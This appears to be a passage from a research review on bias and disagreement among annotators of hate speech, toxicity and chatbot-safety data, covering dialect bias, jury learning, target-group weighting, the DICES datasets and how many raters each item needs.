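Individual prejudices do not always carry over into pooled labels in the same direction. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) looked for the influence of stereotypes in individual labels, majority labels and the predictions of trained classifiers.

In the first stage, 857 American adults labelled 56 posts from Gab, a social network. Earlier annotators had disagreed about these posts, which were about eight groups, including women, immigrants, Muslims and liberals. Participants also rated how intelligent, friendly, helpful and peaceful a typical member of each group was. For each extra point on the eight-point intelligence scale, they gave posts about that group 3% more hate labels. This effect is small, about 23% between the two ends of the scale. It suggests that people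 are slightly less alert to hatred of groups they look down on.

The second stage used the majority labels of 27,665 Gab posts, each labelled by at least three trained research assistants. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name was associated with words for competence in a language model trained on Wikipedia. The relationship was reversed. Posts were more often labelled hateful when they mentioned groups stereotyped as less competent, and annotators disagreed more about these posts.

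Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues offer two explanations. The research assistants were mostly young, educated liberals whose training had covered the consequences of hate speech, so they may have been more alert to attacks on marginalised groups. Alternatively, Gab users may have attacked those groups more often. The researchers cannot separate these explanations because they changed the annotators, the sample of posts and the measure of stereotypes all at once.

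At the third stage, three types of classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts more often when the posts mentioned groups stereotyped as cold or incompetent. The majority label again determined which posts counted as harmless, so these mistakes were in addition to any errors in the labels. Results for missed hateful posts were inconsistent.

### Attempts to correct the labels

Giving annotators more context is the most direct remedy, and it had a sizeable effect in the 2019 experiment. But platforms often don't know an author's race or dialect, and a dialect detector will sometimes guess wrong. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that information about the author can encourage annotators' prejudices.

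A project could instead recruit people who know the dialect, as Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest. Larimore and colleagues would also consider giving more weight to the people the labels affect most. Recruiting by race alone is unlikely to be enough, since Black and White annotators did not differ reliably on the AAE posts. Chance and colleagues also found that annotators did not always agree about slurs that some members of their own communities had reclaimed.

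Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, recruited annotators by dialect for a related task, labelling the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. Three annotators were African American speakers of AAE, and nine didn't speak it. For tweets with many features of AAE, only the three speakers' answers counted towards the final label. Among tweets labelled as containing no anger, a popular emotion classifier detected anger in 60% of those in AAE and 25% of the others.

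The outsiders' labels only partly fit the idea that they mistake AAE for hostility. They saw more disgust in AAE tweets than the AAE speakers did, but the speakers saw more of the other emotions, including anger. Outsiders seeing too much anger therefore can't simply explain the classifier's false positives for anger. Both the outsiders and the models did respond more strongly than the speakers to AAE features that involve profanity. These results are tentative because only three AAE speakers labelled the tweets.

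Other researchers have changed the labels or the training afterwards. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes how Zhou and colleagues relabelled tweets from the second crowd dataset to account for dialect. A model trained on the new labels wrongly flagged fewer Black-aligned tweets. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) aims to reduce the bias during training. Both approaches use the same dialect detector as the 2019 studies, so its mistakes affect both. They also avoid the cost of asking AAE speakers, so nobody has checked whether the corrected labels match how those speakers read the tweets.

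### Newer classifiers and language models

The disparity persists in newer tools. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that the average toxicity score from toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity classifier, was 1.8 times as high for AAE text as for standard American English. As with the earlier comparisons, average scores alone don't show how much of the gap is error.

Large language models can take an author's identity into account without a separate detector if the prompt states that identity. *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation* reports that GPT-4o largely followed human norms about who may use reclaimed slurs. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) had several models apply a hate speech policy to simulated posts with different authors and slurs, and compared their decisions with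 those of 1,854 people. The larger models came close to human judgements, but biases related to demographics and particular words remained, especially in smaller models.

A model can agree with human annotators who are wrong, so it matters whose attitudes it reflects. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2025) asked seven language models to play various characters and answer the attitude questions from *Annotators with Attitudes*. The choice of character usually changed the answers significantly, but few characters scored high for racist beliefs. Varying the character would therefore cover only part of the range of attitudes that human annotators can hold.

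Telling a model who wrote a text can also increase its bias. In *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) found that four open models were far more likely to call the same text "very offensive" when the prompt attributed it to a Black person. Human workers in the 2019 experiment became less likely to call a text offensive when given such a cue, but Sap and colleagues had also told them which expressions to regard as harmless.

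## Ratings by 17,280 people: the majority and the groups under attack

Whether a crowd misreads a dialect depends on who is in it, and the same may be true of toxic comments in general. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) paid 17,280 Americans on Mechanical Turk to rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Participants rated comments in batches of 20 and answered questions about their background, their beliefs and their experience of online harassment. That is about 31 ratings per person, so some people must have completed more than one batch.

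The comments were more contentious than an ordinary sample because Kumar and colleagues chose them by their Perspective API scores and took half from between 0.5 and 0.8, where people in a pilot study had disagreed most. All five ratings were identical for only 15% of comments. Almost all of these were comments that nobody found toxic, since about 53% of the dataset had a median rating of "not at all toxic" and the five ratings matched for 28% of those, or about 15% of the dataset. When all five people found a comment toxic, they chose the same categories for it, such as insult or threat, only 0.4% of the time.

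### Who called more comments toxic

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the other traits constant. The last column of the table converts the odds ratios into percentages, assuming the comparison group flags 30% of comments.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds ratio | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
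| Religion very important | Not important | 1.84 | 44% |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 | 41% |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 | 39% |
| Advanced degree | High school | 1.37 | 37% |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 | 36% |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 | 35% |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 | 33% |
| Conservative | Liberal | 1.02 (not significant) | 31% |
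| Woman | Man | 0.95 (not significant) | 29% |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 | 25% |

LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed flagged more comments, as one would expect if experience teaches people to recognise abuse. But parents also flagged more, and the largest difference was between people who thought religion very important and those who thought it unimportant. Neither trait suggests special knowledge of harassment. In this model, having been the target of toxic content was associated with higher odds of flagging a comment (1.48 times) and having witnessed it with lower odds (0.78 times), so someone with both experiences has odds only 1.16 times those of someone with neither. Participants answered the questions about these experiences after the rating task, so the comments they had just read may have affected their answers.

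The dataset does not record whom each comment is about, so the estimates apply to a random comment rather than to an attack on the participant's own group. LGBTQ+ participants may have recognised abuse that others missed, or they may have applied a lower threshold to all comments.

People within each group still differed a great deal. Kumar and colleagues looked for the Perspective score above which a filter should hide comments, using one threshold for everyone, one for each demographic group and one for each person. The single threshold matched people's wishes 37% of the time, thresholds by age group 44% and personal thresholds 68%. They describe the last result as an 86% improvement in accuracy, but most of that gain comes from the single threshold's low accuracy. They chose thresholds to maximise the F1 score, not accuracy, and the precision and accuracy they report imply that a filter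 that hid nothing would have been right roughly 60% of the time. They also don't mention testing the thresholds on separate data, and a threshold fitted to one person's 20 ratings will tend to match those ratings better than new ones.

### Whose opinion the majority label matches

If people flag comments at different rates, a majority label will match some people's judgements better than others'. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, calculated the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels in three datasets, which covered hate speech, emotion and sentiment (whether a text is positive or negative). For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3. For sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement with the majority. These figures overstate agreement,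 because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority label.

Some of the annotators with low scores may have been careless, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared demographic groups in the sentiment data. White annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black annotators had an average of 0.37, a statistically significant difference. Differences by gender and politics were not significant.

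This is weak evidence about hate speech, because the annotators rated sentiment and the gap is only about a fifth of the standard deviation within each group. The reported test also implies 2,390 observations from 1,481 annotators, which makes its significance somewhat doubtful. There is better evidence that a majority label can be far from the views of a third of the people who produced it. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish every annotator's labels and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the annotators.

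### Separating opinions from slips

A classifier's output can differ from an annotator's label because the annotator holds a minority opinion or made a mistake. Such mistakes are common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of methods for handling disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers around 25% of the time across four language tasks.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to remove people's slips from the labels while keeping their opinions. They define a person's primary label as the label they would choose most often if asked about the same item repeatedly with no memory of earlier answers. They applied the method to 1.8 million comments released by Jigsaw, which included 100,696 repeated judgements. For a yes-or-no label, the method has four steps.

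1. Estimate how often people slip. If a person departs from their primary label with probability f, two answers to the same question will differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2. Gordon and colleagues did this separately for comments with similar splits of votes. For comments on which 55% to 60% of the votes were for "toxic", repeated answers differed 29.1% of the time, so f is about 17.6%.
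2. Correct the vote. If a share s of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the expected share of "toxic" votes is v = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f. Solving for s gives (v − f)/(1 − 2f). Six "toxic" votes out of ten therefore become an estimated 65% of people who hold that opinion.
3. Draw new labels from the corrected split, ten or more for each comment.
4. Score the classifier against each of these labels in turn instead of against the majority.

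A classifier that always gave the majority label would get a perfect AUC of 1 in an ordinary test, but 0.73 against people's primary labels. Gordon and colleagues tested a real classifier, and its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73. By contrast, when they applied the method to labels for the sense of a word in a sentence, the majority label matched 99.7% of primary labels.

The perfect predictor of majority labels had a recall of only 49% on the "toxic" primary labels, so about half of the settled opinions that a comment was toxic came from people who were in the minority on that comment.

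Gordon and colleagues describe such scores as the highest that any classifier could achieve, which is correct for accuracy but not for the AUC. Their perfect predictor outputs only yes or no. A classifier that outputs a graded score could rank a comment that 40% of people find toxic above one that nobody does, and would get a higher AUC. The result also depends on how one estimates slips. A second method, which infers slips from patterns across annotators and needs no repeated judgements, gives the perfect predictor an AUC of 0.81.

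The correction removes only part of the noise. Gordon and colleagues checked it on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times. The correction moved the AUC 35.5% of the way towards the AUC calculated from each person's most frequent answer. The method also cannot detect mistakes that a person makes every time. An annotator who always mistakes a friendly expression in African American English for an insult will give the same label each time, so the method will treat the misreading as a stable opinion.

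### A jury of predicted votes

Scoring a classifier against individuals shows how many people disagree with it, but the operator still has to decide whose view it should follow. In most systems, the makeup of the annotator pool decides this by default. Gordon, Patel and colleagues wanted operators to make the choice openly, and built the system in *Jury Learning* (2022) on the ratings that Kumar and colleagues had collected.

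The operator fills 12 jury seats by describing who should sit in each, for example a Black woman or a conservative man. A model then predicts how every annotator in the dataset who fits one of these descriptions would rate a new comment. The program draws 100 juries that match the 12 seats and averages the 12 predicted ratings in each. The median of those averages is the verdict, and a verdict of at least 1 ("slightly toxic") counts as toxic. No person judges the comment, and the method does not simulate deliberation.

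The model works like a film recommendation system, which predicts a person's opinion from their past ratings and those of similar people. But nobody has rated the new comment yet, so the model has to start from its text.

Changing a single juror can reverse the verdict. Suppose the model predicts an average rating of 2.0 from members of the group that a comment mentions and 0.6 from everyone else. A jury with three members of the group averages 0.95, so the comment counts as harmless. With four members, the average is 1.07 and the comment counts as toxic. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict, which shows operators how fragile the decision is. Operators can also vary the jury by subject, for instance by giving women more seats when a comment is about women's rights.

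The jury model predicted individual annotators' ratings considerably better than a standard classifier, which gives each comment a single score. On the scale from 0 to 4, the classifier's average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model's errors were 0.62 and 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyse 16 of the designs. Compared with the annotators who labelled an average comment, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. Ten moderators said they had prioritised groups that the sample comments targeted. On average, the juries reversed 13.6% of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that the original annotators had disagreed on more than usual.

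We can't credit the whole 13.6% to the choice of jurors, because the jury system and the standard classifier are different models. The jury system was also better at predicting the average rating from a comment's actual annotators (an error of 0.27, against 0.41 for the classifier). Some decisions would probably have changed even with a jury that mirrored the dataset. Comparing two juries in the same system would have isolated the effect of juror choice. Nobody convened real people to check whether they would vote as the model predicted.

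Gordon and colleagues warn that an operator could fill the jury with racists, deliberately or by accident, which would make the classifier racist. A platform could also use the jury to avoid taking a position and to deflect blame for its decisions. To guard against this, Gordon and colleagues want operators to publish the composition of their juries so that the people affected can challenge it. They also note that the system needs sensitive facts about annotators, such as their sexual orientation, which someone might recover from the data.

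### The case for asking the target group

An operator choosing a jury may not realise whom a comment attacks. In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) therefore built a system that identifies the target group and predicts how its members would rate the comment.

They give two reasons for heeding the target group. Its members bear the harm, and they are likely to have the most relevant experience of it. The first reason would justify giving members a say even if they were no better than anyone else at interpreting a comment. The second depends on their experience helping them interpret it, which it may do for a coded insult but not for a plain one that everybody understands.

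Giving the target group's ratings extra weight makes most sense when the label is meant to record harm to that group. It would distort the estimate in a survey of a whole population. When raters are applying a written rule, members of the group can explain what a phrase means or how people use it, but belonging to the group does not settle what the rule forbids.

Fleisig and colleagues also used the survey data in one part of their system, which predicts an annotator's rating from the comment and a short description of that person. The description includes demographics, such as race and education, and survey answers, such as which kinds of website the person uses and whether they think toxic comments are a problem. Adding this information cut the average error for individual ratings from 0.88 to 0.69 on the five-point scale.

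A second part of the system identifies the group that a comment targets. In a check of 100 comments, its answer was fully correct for 58% and at least partly correct for 81%. The complete system predicted the average rating of annotators who belonged to the group it identified with an error of 0.59, against 0.76 for a model that used only the text. Both errors were higher when those annotators had found the comment offensive (0.80 and 0.96). An error of this size can easily move a comment from "slightly toxic" to "not at all toxic", so the system is better suited to selecting comments for review, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest, than to making the final decision about them.

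If the second part identifies the wrong group, the system predicts that group's ratings, and the test checks the predictions against that group's answers too. The measured error can therefore be small even though the system did not predict the ratings of the people under attack.

The data contain few ratings from target groups. About 16% of Kumar and colleagues' participants identified as LGBTQ+. If the five raters of each comment were drawn at random, 42% of comments would have no LGBTQ+ rater, and only 3% would have a majority of LGBTQ+ raters. About 1% of participants were non-binary, so around 95% of comments would have no non-binary rater. The published categories record how important religion is to each participant but not which religion they follow, so we can't tell how Muslim or Jewish participants rated comments about Muslims or Jews.

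Members of a group also disagree with one another, as Chance and colleagues found for reclaimed slurs. One or two ratings are too few to tell whether a group is united or split. Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict how much target-group members would differ over a comment, but their predictions were still quite inaccurate. They warn against treating a group as if it had a single opinion, and say that a model is no substitute for recruiting members of the group.

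The approach is also difficult to apply in two other cases. Some comments set one group against another, for example by accusing members of one of attacking the other, so both groups' judgements may need to be considered. In countries that persecute a group, its members may not be able to identify themselves safely. All the annotators in this study lived in the United States or Canada.

### Pools recruited by identity

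A project can pay members of a group to rate comments instead of predicting their ratings. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, researchers at Google and Jigsaw had a contractor recruit three pools of Americans aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third LGBTQ people and a third neither.

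The table compares each recruited pool's odds of applying a label with the control pool's.

| Label | African American pool | LGBTQ pool |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Attack on someone's identity | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Insult | 0.94 | 1.08 |
| Profanity | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| Threat | 1.40 | 1.22 |

Apart from threats, the differences are tiny, much smaller than the gap of 1.64 between LGBTQ+ and other participants in Kumar and colleagues' survey. One possible reason is that everyone in the three pools had first passed a screening test whose worked explanations may have taught them a common standard. Another is that the ratios cover all 25,500 comments, which could average out a larger difference on comments about a pool's own group.

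The averages also hide disagreement in both directions. On about 12% of comments, a recruited pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. One comment read "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family". Four of the five control raters but none of the LGBTQ raters called it toxic. Another comment remarked that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was Black and the victims White. All five African American raters but none of the control raters called it toxic.

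The researchers picked these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps, and chance alone will produce some large gaps between groups of five. If ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two groups of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more over a tenth of the time. A standard deviation of one point is large for a four-point scale, so chance probably explains some of the 12% but not all of it. Among comments with a large gap, 71% mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 50% of comments on which the pools' averages matched, which also suggests that the gaps weren't all due to chance. A second control pool would have shown more precisely how much disagreement to expect by chance.

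The researchers also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings. The table gives each classifier's AUC on two outside tests. HateCheck is a published set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, and Civil Comments is the collection the study's comments came from.

| Test | Control pool | LGBTQ pool | African American pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

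No pool's ratings were best on both tests. The Civil Comments labels came from annotators who weren't selected by identity, so a classifier that had correctly learned LGBTQ raters' views would lose points wherever the two groups disagreed. The scores therefore can't show which pool labelled better.

### What demographics add to a person's own ratings

If demographic groups differ so little on average, knowing a person's group should help little in predicting their ratings. The two models built on the survey data provide a rough test of this. The table gives the average error in predicting individual ratings, on the scale from 0 to 4.

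| Information used besides the text | Gordon and colleagues | Fleisig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Demographics | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | – | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | – | 0.69 |
| Annotator's ID number | – | 0.92 |
| Demographics and ID number | 0.61 | 0.85 |

In the jury model, demographics reduced the error by 0.09, and adding the individual's identity reduced it by a further 0.20. The larger reduction makes sense because a person's past ratings reflect any influence of their background as well as everything particular to them. Gordon and colleagues did not test a version with individuals but without demographics, so we can't tell from their figures how much demographics add once a model can use a person's past ratings.

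Xu and Jurgens cite 2023 work by Orlikowski and colleagues as evidence that modelling demographics explicitly may bring only limited gains. They warn of the ecological fallacy, which is inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. They also cite evidence that moral values influence judgements of offensiveness more than region or culture does. This fits the link that Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues found between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts.

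Fleisig and colleagues' results seem to show the opposite, since descriptions of people helped and ID numbers did not. The researchers suggest that their language model made poor use of arbitrary numbers. But the descriptions nearly identified individuals, because fewer than 9% of the distinct combinations of answers belonged to more than one annotator. The researchers divided the data by comment, so the same people could appear in both the training and the test data. Some of the improvement to 0.69 may therefore come from recognising individuals by their profiles, not from anything general about their groups.

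The smaller differences in the table also call for some caution. When Fleisig and colleagues added one trait at a time to the text, adding race left the error at 0.88 and adding gender raised it to 1.0. A well-trained model should do no worse when given useless information, so the increase of 0.12 suggests that training can shift the error by as much as adding demographics reduced it.

Demographics can be useful even if they predict ratings only weakly. A project has no past ratings from people it has yet to recruit, so demographic questions are one of the few ways to make sure the pool is varied. The dispute over prediction also doesn't affect Fleisig and colleagues' first argument. Even if LGBTQ people's ratings varied as much as everyone else's, a comment attacking them would harm them and not the other raters. But in that case, an operator who gave their ratings extra weight should expect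 different decisions on particular comments, with no general shift towards strictness.

### Grouping people by how they label

A project that has no demographic information, or doubts its value, can group annotators by the labels they gave. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) did this with 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering hate speech, sentiment and emotion. They needed only anonymous annotator IDs.

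The researchers measured agreement between each pair of annotators on the items both had labelled, using kappa where each item had one label. They then used a standard clustering program to sort the annotators into groups that tended to agree. The number of groups usually matched the smallest number of annotators for any item, often three. For instance, the program sorted the 11 people who had labelled sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin into groups of three, three and five. The researchers pooled each group's labels by vote and trained a classifier to predict each group's answer separately. This takes far less computing than modelling every annotator.

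Belay and colleagues report that classifiers trained in this way outperformed both those trained on majority labels and those that modelled each annotator. However, they scored the final predictions against the majority label, so the improvement means that modelling several groups helps to predict what most annotators said, much as training on vote shares helped Wulczyn and colleagues. It does not show that minority views had more influence on the final decision.

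The method also needs annotators who have labelled many of the same items. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the same five people rated all 20 comments in a batch, so most pairs of participants have no comment in common and their agreement can't be measured.

Even when clustering correctly identifies a group of annotators who agree, it cannot show why. They might all know what a slur means, apply a lenient standard or habitually click "neutral", and project staff would have to ask them to find out.

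## 123 raters for every conversation: how many judgements are enough

With only five ratings per comment, as in Kumar and colleagues' survey, it is hard to tell whether a single "toxic" vote was a slip or the opinion of a large minority. To build DICES-350, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) had 123 Americans judge the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations, and recorded each person's age group, gender and ethnicity. A companion collection, DICES-990, has 60 to 70 ratings for each of 990 conversations, from raters in India and the United States.

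The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke it into unsafe replies, and the raters judged its last reply. Their 16 questions covered much more than hate speech: harmful content, unfair bias (which includes inciting hatred), misinformation, political statements and breaches of company policy, such as promoting a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the researchers recorded that rater as judging the conversation unsafe. Two raters could therefore both call a conversation unsafe for unrelated reasons. Because one "yes" was enough, someone who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of the questions would call about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

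Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104. They removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, so the share of women rose from about half to 55%. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023), which analyses both collections, lists unusually frequent disagreement with other raters among the warning signs of poor work. That criterion can flag raters who honestly disagree as well as careless ones, though the team checked flagged raters' answers by hand before removing anyone.

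### Differences between groups of raters

Of all the ratings, 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". In one conversation, the human suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot says it will be there when they return. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters but only 36% of the 25 White raters. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and chance alone would produce a few gaps this large among 350 conversations, but the history of lynching makes chance a less likely explanation here.

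Across both collections, neither ethnicity nor gender had a clear effect by itself, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find a conversation unsafe, while East Asian women's odds of doing so were about 54% lower than White men's. But adding such combinations hardly improved the statistical model, which explained about 60% of the variation in ratings with or without them. Homan and colleagues also call age a strong predictor, but they contradict themselves about whether older or younger raters were stricter.

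Groups also differed in how much their members agreed with one another. *GRASP* (2023), which proposes a way of measuring this, found the most agreement among White men and the least among Asian women. Neither age nor gender alone was associated with agreement, but gender mattered within ethnic groups. The result depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found the most agreement among Latine raters on one measure and among White raters on two others.

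Even a dataset with many ratings can include few people from a particular group. The two collections together contain over 101,000 judgements, each by one rater about one conversation, but only ten of the raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues estimate that Indigenous raters with no more than a high school education had 3.12 times White raters' odds of calling a conversation unsafe. The 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, so the data are compatible with no difference. Having the same ten people rate more conversations would measure their own views more precisely, but would add little information about the views of other Indigenous people.

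DICES-350 has the same problem on a smaller scale. If half of its 23 Black raters call a conversation unsafe, the estimated share of all Black Americans who would agree has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, even if the 23 are a random sample. For a group of only ten raters who share a combination of traits, the margin is about 31 points.

### The crowd and the safety experts

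Experts who write Google's rating guidelines also labelled all 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a group of five checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. Only the experts said "unsafe" on 30% of all conversations, and only the crowd's majority did on 4%. If about half of the conversations were unsafe by the experts' standard, as the sampling plan suggests, the crowd's majority missed around three in five of the unsafe ones.

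With 104 raters, chance in who was asked can't explain most of this gap. The experts may have applied the guidelines more fully because they wrote them, or they may have been more cautious than the public. Requiring a majority also sets a high threshold, so a conversation that 40% of raters consider unsafe counts as safe, although a company might well want to act on it. Lowering the threshold would bring the crowd's labels closer to the experts' on some conversations, but it would also flag more conversations that the experts consider safe.

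### What a larger panel can settle

Suppose 40% of a population finds a conversation unsafe, so the population's majority label is "safe". The table shows how often most of a random panel will vote "unsafe", with two other conversations for comparison. The last column gives the standard error, the typical distance between the panel's share of "unsafe" votes and the true 40%.

| Raters | "Unsafe" majority if 20% find it unsafe | If 40% do | If 48% do | Standard error of the share, if 40% do |
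|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 48% | 49 points |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 47% | 28 points |
| 5 | 6% | 32% | 46% | 22 points |
| 11 | 1% | 25% | 45% | 15 points |
| 101 | Under 0.1% | 2% | 34% | 5 points |

Three raters are often enough when opinion is lopsided. If 40% of people hold the minority view, a majority vote of 11 raters still gives the wrong label a quarter of the time, while a vote of 101 is nearly always right. If 48% hold it, even 101 raters give the wrong label about a third of the time, but a yes-or-no label poorly describes opinion that is so evenly split.

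Estimating the share of people who find a conversation unsafe is more useful when the conversation is contested, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many raters. A margin of 10 percentage points either way needs about 92 raters, and a margin of 5 points needs about 370. DICES-350 therefore has enough raters to distinguish a conversation that 40% of people find unsafe from one that 60% find unsafe, but not from one that 45% find unsafe.

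### More conversations or more raters

Most projects can't afford 100 raters for every item, so they must divide a fixed budget between labelling more items and getting more raters per item. The best division depends on the project's goal and on whether the same people judge every item.

Suppose a company has paid for 1,000 judgements and wants to estimate how often people find its chatbot's replies unsafe. On average, 33% of people find a reply unsafe, but this share varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. People also differ in strictness, and the rates at which they say "unsafe" have a standard deviation of 15 points. The table gives standard errors in percentage points for this invented case. The third column again uses a conversation that 40% of people find unsafe.

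| Conversations | Raters for each | Error for one conversation's share | Error for the overall rate, new raters for each conversation | Error for the overall rate, same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 49 | 1.5 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 15 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 | 20 | 11 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 5 | 8.0 | 8.1 |

If new people judge each conversation, one rater per conversation gives the best estimate of the overall rate, because a second opinion on the same conversation adds less information than an opinion on a new one. If the same people judge everything, one rater is the worst choice because the result depends on how strict that person is. About 20 raters is best in that case. More raters always improve the judgement of an individual conversation, but the company learns about fewer conversations.

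Evidence from machine translation favours rating more items over rating each item more times. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) repeatedly drew small samples from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators and checked whether the samples ranked translation systems in the same order. Rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. They explain that the result depends on whether raters or documents vary more, and warn that it may not hold for less expert raters.

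They also found an easy way to reduce the effect of raters' strictness. Rankings became much more stable when the same rater judged every system's translation of a given document, because a strict rater then marked down all the systems on that document.

### Simulating the choice

Very few datasets have enough ratings to test many ways of dividing a budget. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses simulations based on seven real datasets. The simulations generate ratings for a panel of people and for two AI models. Model A's answers have the same distribution as the people's, while model B's are slightly distorted. Each model answers each item as many times as there are raters. Since model A is better by design, the simulations can show how many judgements a statistical test needs to detect the difference.

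On Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, a small distortion required 10,000 judgements, one twice as large required 2,000, and one four times as large required 500. These figures come from comparing the models' average rating of each item with the people's average. On a set of tweets about Brexit labelled for hate speech, even the largest distortion required 10,000. The best results usually came with 50 to 100 raters per item, and Homan and colleagues conclude that five to ten are not enough for many common measures. They also say that a test with 1,000 items needs at least 25 raters for each. That can't be a universal minimum, because 500 judgements in total were enough for the most distorted model on the toxicity data.

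Those simulations treated ratings as numbers. A successor, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; published at a conference in 2026), used categories such as "safe" and "unsafe" and compared several ways of scoring a model. Accuracy measures whether the model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the shares of model and human answers in each category. The table shows the smallest budgets that reliably detected one fixed level of distortion, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

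| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 1,000 judgements (1 rater) | 500 judgements (80 raters) |
| Toxicity ratings | 2,500 judgements (1 rater) | 1,000 judgements (120 raters) |
| D3CODE | 2,500 judgements (2 raters) | 1,000 judgements (140 raters) |

For every dataset, 1,000 judgements or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the cheapest option almost always had more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a wider audience, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. The table supports this for projects where the range of opinion matters. Projects that score by majority label may not need even three to five raters per item, and would do better to spend the money on more items.

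### Keeping track of who gave each rating

These simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, even though most raters judge many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), Pandita, Welty and colleagues dropped that assumption by resampling real raters together with their answers, so that a strict rater stayed strict across items. For DICES, they drew one panel to judge every conversation. For the toxicity data, they drew batches of 20 comments, then a set of raters for each batch.

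They again compared an ideal model with one that had some of its answers randomly altered. The table gives the smallest budgets that were enough to detect the difference. "Vote shares" means the average gap between the model's vote shares and the people's.

| Dataset | Share of answers altered | Scored by majority label | Scored by vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 30% | 5,000 judgements (40 raters) | 1,000 judgements (100 raters) |
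| DICES-350 | 20% | Not detected with 50,000 | 2,500 judgements (100 raters) |
| Toxicity ratings | 30% | 2,500 judgements (1 rater) | 1,000 judgements (20 raters) |
| Toxicity ratings | 20% | 5,000 judgements (1 rater) | 2,500 judgements (10 raters) |

If the analysis had ignored who gave each rating, 500 judgements would have seemed enough for the toxicity test, instead of 2,500. These figures are for scoring by majority label with 30% of answers altered. A researcher who relied on the lower figure could easily fail to detect a real difference between two models.

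These numbers are approximate. Pandita and colleagues tested only nine budgets, so a budget given as 5,000 means only that 2,500 was too few and 5,000 was enough. They tested at most 100 raters per item, so the best number of raters for DICES could be higher.

### Why the answers differ

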